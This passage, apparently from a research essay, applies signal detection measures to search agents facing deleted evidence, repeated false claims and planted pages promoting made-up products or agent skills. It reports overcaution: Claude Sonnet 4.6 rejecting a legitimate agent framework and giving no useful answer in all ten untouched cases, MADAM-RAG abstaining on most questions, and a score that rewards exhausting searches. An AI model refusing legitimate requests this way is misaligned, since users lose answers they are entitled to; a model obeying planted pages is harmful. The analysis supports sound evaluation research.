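| Agent | Doubts false pages | Doubts true pages | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Discerning but slow to doubt | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Distrusts nearly everything | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |

If the test used only false pages, the slow doubter would score below the other two agents. Including true pages shows that it is almost as discerning as the best agent, and that the distrustful agent can't tell true pages from false ones at all.

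The simplest version of the theory, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses to model a memory test, assumes that every case produces some amount of suspicion. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for good cases and one for bad. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). The observer raises the alarm when the suspicion passes a fixed level, the criterion c. If H is the alarm rate on bad cases and F is the rate on good ones, then

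d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing. The value of c is negative if the observer is quick to doubt and positive if the observer is slow to doubt.

Bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts this for language models that review work. A longer record of the steps taken could make the reviewer reject more correct work, even if it could still distinguish good work from bad as well as before.

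### Knowing when the evidence is missing

Yang and colleagues report how often agents abstain when the evidence has been deleted, which is correct, and how often they abstain when it is still there, which is a missed opportunity. These two rates give a d′, which measures how well an agent tells the two cases apart. The 7B EchoSpec agent abstains 37.6% of the time in the first case and 27.8% in the second, so its d′ is z(37.6%) − z(27.8%) = −0.32 − (−0.59) = 0.27.

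| Agent | Abstains, evidence deleted | Abstains, evidence intact | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, with a prompt that allows abstention | 36.6% | 30.2% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% | 0.74 | 0.31 |

With a d′ of 0.27, the agent would be more suspicious of a question with deleted evidence than of one with intact evidence in about 58% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the Llama agent, the figure is about 70%.

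With 1,114 questions, chance could move each d′ by about 0.1 in either direction, so the Qwen agent may be no more sensitive than Search-R1. The Llama agent is clearly more sensitive, although its result comes from one training run.

Training also made the Qwen model less likely to abstain on the deleted-evidence questions and the Llama model far more likely to. Before training, Qwen abstained on 49.2% of them and Llama on 5.0%. Yang and colleagues say the models they tested before training EchoSpec abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was gone. That puts the untrained Qwen model's d′ between about 0.13 and 0.25, close to the trained agent's.

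The low d′ may reflect weak searching as much as poor judgment, since an agent that fails to find the evidence can't tell whether it exists. Suppose an agent always answers when it has the evidence and otherwise abstains 37.6% of the time, whether or not the evidence exists. If it finds the evidence for 26% of the intact questions, it abstains on 27.8% of all intact questions. These are exactly the Qwen agent's two abstention rates. The same model fits the Llama agent's rates if that agent finds the evidence for 52% of the intact questions. So an agent could recognize perfectly whether it had the evidence and still get a d′ of 0.27. Counting abstentions separately for runs that found the evidence and runs that didn't would show which explanation is right.

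The penalty for wrong answers mostly seems to change the agent's bias toward answering or abstaining. Removing it cut the full method's abstention rate on deleted-evidence questions from 39.6% to 20.6% in runs with the same random seed. The agent attempted more questions and got more of them wrong, and its precision on ordinary questions, the share of attempted answers that are right, fell from 48.4% to 42.3%.

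### What blanket doubt looks like

A low rate of false answers can be misleading. One example is MADAM-RAG, a defense in which several agents debate the retrieved passages. With one copy of a false claim in the corpus, its conditional deference was 7.4%, compared with 14.3% for EchoSpec, which makes MADAM-RAG look more careful.

MADAM-RAG abstained on 76% of the questions with an unaltered corpus and on 84.4% when the evidence was missing, which gives a d′ of about 0.30 and a c of −0.86. Its sensitivity is about the same as the Qwen agent's, but the two differ in how readily they abstain. Its doubt also didn't protect it from repeated claims. With eight copies of the claim, its conditional deference rose to 48.4%, and it answered only 2.8% of all questions correctly.

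A prompt can shift the bias in the same way. Yang and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model a defensive prompt, and it abstained slightly more often when the evidence was missing (52.7% with the prompt, 49.2% without). But it followed a false claim repeated in eight copies about as often as before (61.0% with the prompt, 58.8% without).

### When the repeated claim is true

An agent that ignores repeated claims also loses the correct ones. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over the Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 test sets:

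| Agent | Unchanged corpus | Eight true copies | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 46.7 | 5.5 |
| Search-R1 | 26.3 | 56.1 | 6.8 |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 | 43.7 | 16.7 |

EchoSpec scores 12.4 points lower than Search-R1 when the copies are true and 9.9 points higher when they are false. It therefore gives more right answers only if more than about 56% of the repeated claims it encounters are false. Most repeated claims on the web are probably true, so the more gullible Search-R1 would often do better on this measure.

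The training mix may explain part of this. About 73% of the reinforcement learning corpora with bare repeated claims contained false ones. Among the worked examples, about four contained false copies for every one that contained true copies. An agent trained on this mix should learn to discount repetition more than it would need to on the ordinary web. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the ratio. Doing so would be an easy way to find out how much of the resistance is a learned expectation that repeated claims are false.

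The comparison counts only correct answers, so it leaves out the harm done by false ones. EchoSpec's agent answered correctly in 43.7% of the runs with eight true copies but retrieved the primary evidence in 31.3%, so it answered correctly without that evidence in at least 12% of them. The agent must still accept some unsupported claims or answer from memory.

The results on altered articles are similar. When the researchers rewrote the primary evidence to give a different answer, the EchoSpec agent kept about 56% of its usual accuracy, compared with 66% for Search-R1 and 51% for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the loss to the agent abstaining when an altered passage contradicts what it remembers, which their scoring counts as a mistake. But in real use, if Hearst's article gave 1890 and the agent remembered 1887, declining to answer would be reasonable.

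### The price on ordinary questions

On the seven standard question sets, with no planted documents, EchoSpec answers fewer questions correctly than Search-R1 but makes far fewer mistakes. Exact match is 34.9% for EchoSpec and 38.4% for Search-R1. Precision is 47.1% for EchoSpec and the same 38.4% for Search-R1, which almost never abstains. For every 100 questions, that works out to roughly:

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
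|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine, base version | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 38 | 62 | 0 |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 41 | 30 |
| MADAM-RAG | 19 | 15 | 66 |

Which agent is best depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, EchoSpec beats Search-R1 once k is above about 0.16, and AutoRefine once k is above about 0.6. Above about 0.66, MADAM-RAG overtakes EchoSpec, even though it abstains on two questions out of three. EchoSpec is therefore the best of these five only in a narrow range, and better searching would help it more than extra caution.

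There is good evidence that EchoSpec's abstentions are not random. Yang and colleagues found that Search-R1 was wrong on 77.9% of the questions that EchoSpec declined and 56.4% of those that EchoSpec answered. Put the other way round, EchoSpec declined about 32% of the questions that Search-R1 got wrong and 15% of those it got right, which gives a d′ of about 0.58. The same calculation for the Llama version, compared with a Llama agent trained on exact match, gives about 0.88.

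These values are higher than those for deleted evidence. A hard question may leave many signs, such as search results that don't fit, while a question with one hidden passage can look much like an ordinary failed search. The comparison also uses another agent's mistakes as a stand-in for difficulty. It shows that the trained agent declines sensibly, but Yang and colleagues didn't report the same breakdown for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the agent learned this from training.

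### A score that can reward giving up

*DeepStress* tries to credit caution with its reliability-aware score. A right answer earns 1. A wrong answer, or one without the proper markers, earns 0. Abstaining, or running out of searches, earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the evidence:

ρ = share that looks trustworthy × share that is relevant × share that is true

Suppose every document is relevant and looks trustworthy, but only half are true. Then ρ is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and each abstention earns half a point. An agent that gets six questions right, abstains on two and gets two wrong scores (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7.

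An agent that always abstains would score 0.5 in the same setting, 0 with fully reliable evidence, and a perfect 1 with worthless evidence. None of the 12 systems reached 1 when one property of the documents was at its worst. The best, GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 0.96, and Search-R1 scored 0.37. Scores on good and bad evidence therefore have to be considered together, as *DeepStress* acknowledges.

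A more serious problem appears in the setting with disreputable but accurate pages. Search-R1 answered 79.0% of those questions correctly and scored 0.79. High-effort GPT-5-mini answered 33.0% correctly and ran out of searches on 62.7%, yet scored 0.96. *DeepStress* argues that an agent shouldn't have to rely on a source that looks unreliable, even if its content is true. That is a fair reason to excuse an abstention, but using up 100 searches without answering is a different behavior. *DeepStress* suggests that running out of searches could earn half a point less, which would lower GPT-5-mini's score to about 0.65, below Search-R1's.

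The abstention rates behind the score are more informative. Each d′ in this table compares abstention with one kind of bad document against abstention with good ones:

| System | Abstains, good documents | d′, irrelevant | d′, false | d′, disreputable but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiqaDR | 8.5% | 1.07 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 14.0% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

SpiqaDR detects useless search results but is much worse at detecting false ones, while GPT-5-mini detects both about equally well. A single measure of "robustness to bad documents" would hide that difference. These tests are also easier than one that deletes a single passage from a large corpus, because every document the agent receives has the same fault.

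### Rejecting legitimate sources

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found drawbacks to doubt in much larger models. In their test, SearchGEO, 13 models answered 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers added pages promoting made-up products and services to real Google results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the made-up product or service, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of the cases with planted pages and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

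Claude and GPT look almost equally discerning in that test. In a smaller one, the researchers asked both models to recommend "skills", add-ons that a user installs in an AI agent. The ten scenarios involved OpenClaw, a real open-source agent framework, and the researchers ran each with untouched search results and with three planted pages that all recommended a made-up skill:

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
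|---|---|---|
| Rejected OpenClaw or its skills, untouched results | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gave no useful answer, untouched results | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Recommended the made-up skill, planted pages | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude rejected nearly everything and GPT accepted everything, so neither showed much ability to tell the real option from the fake one. With only ten scenarios, the gap between Claude's 8 and 10 rejections could be chance.

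Claude didn't doubt every option, however. In four scenarios, the researchers replaced a risky task with a read-only one, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude then stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also rejected none of the legitimate options in three scenarios with another agent framework, Hermes Agent, or in eight with ordinary developer tools. It seems to have reacted to the stakes and to OpenClaw in particular.

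Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to examine sources, look for two or three independent ones, and treat web content as potentially hostile. It cut the rate of planted recommendations from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues measured false rejections only in the skills test, without this prompt, so the drop could come from better judgment or from more suspicion.

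### Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

A model that doubts the right number of pages may still doubt the wrong ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measures how well a model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones and how much it trusts sources overall. Its measure of source discernment is a correlation, so 0 means a source's reliability makes no consistent difference. GPT-5-mini scored 0.023, which is indistinguishable from 0.

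A model could score low for a sensible reason. It might discount any claim that a prompt merely attributes to an outlet, whichever outlet it is. If so, it should pay more attention to the source once the prompt states that someone has verified the claim or that the model found it in a web search. GPT-5-mini's score didn't rise in either case (0.014 and 0.002).

The same model reacted to the junk pages in *DeepStress*, but those had much stronger cues than an outlet's name. So an agent can react strongly to a page that looks disreputable and still give a careful publisher no more weight than a careless one. EchoSpec's agents got no practice at distinguishing careful publishers from careless ones, because their passages had no source labels.
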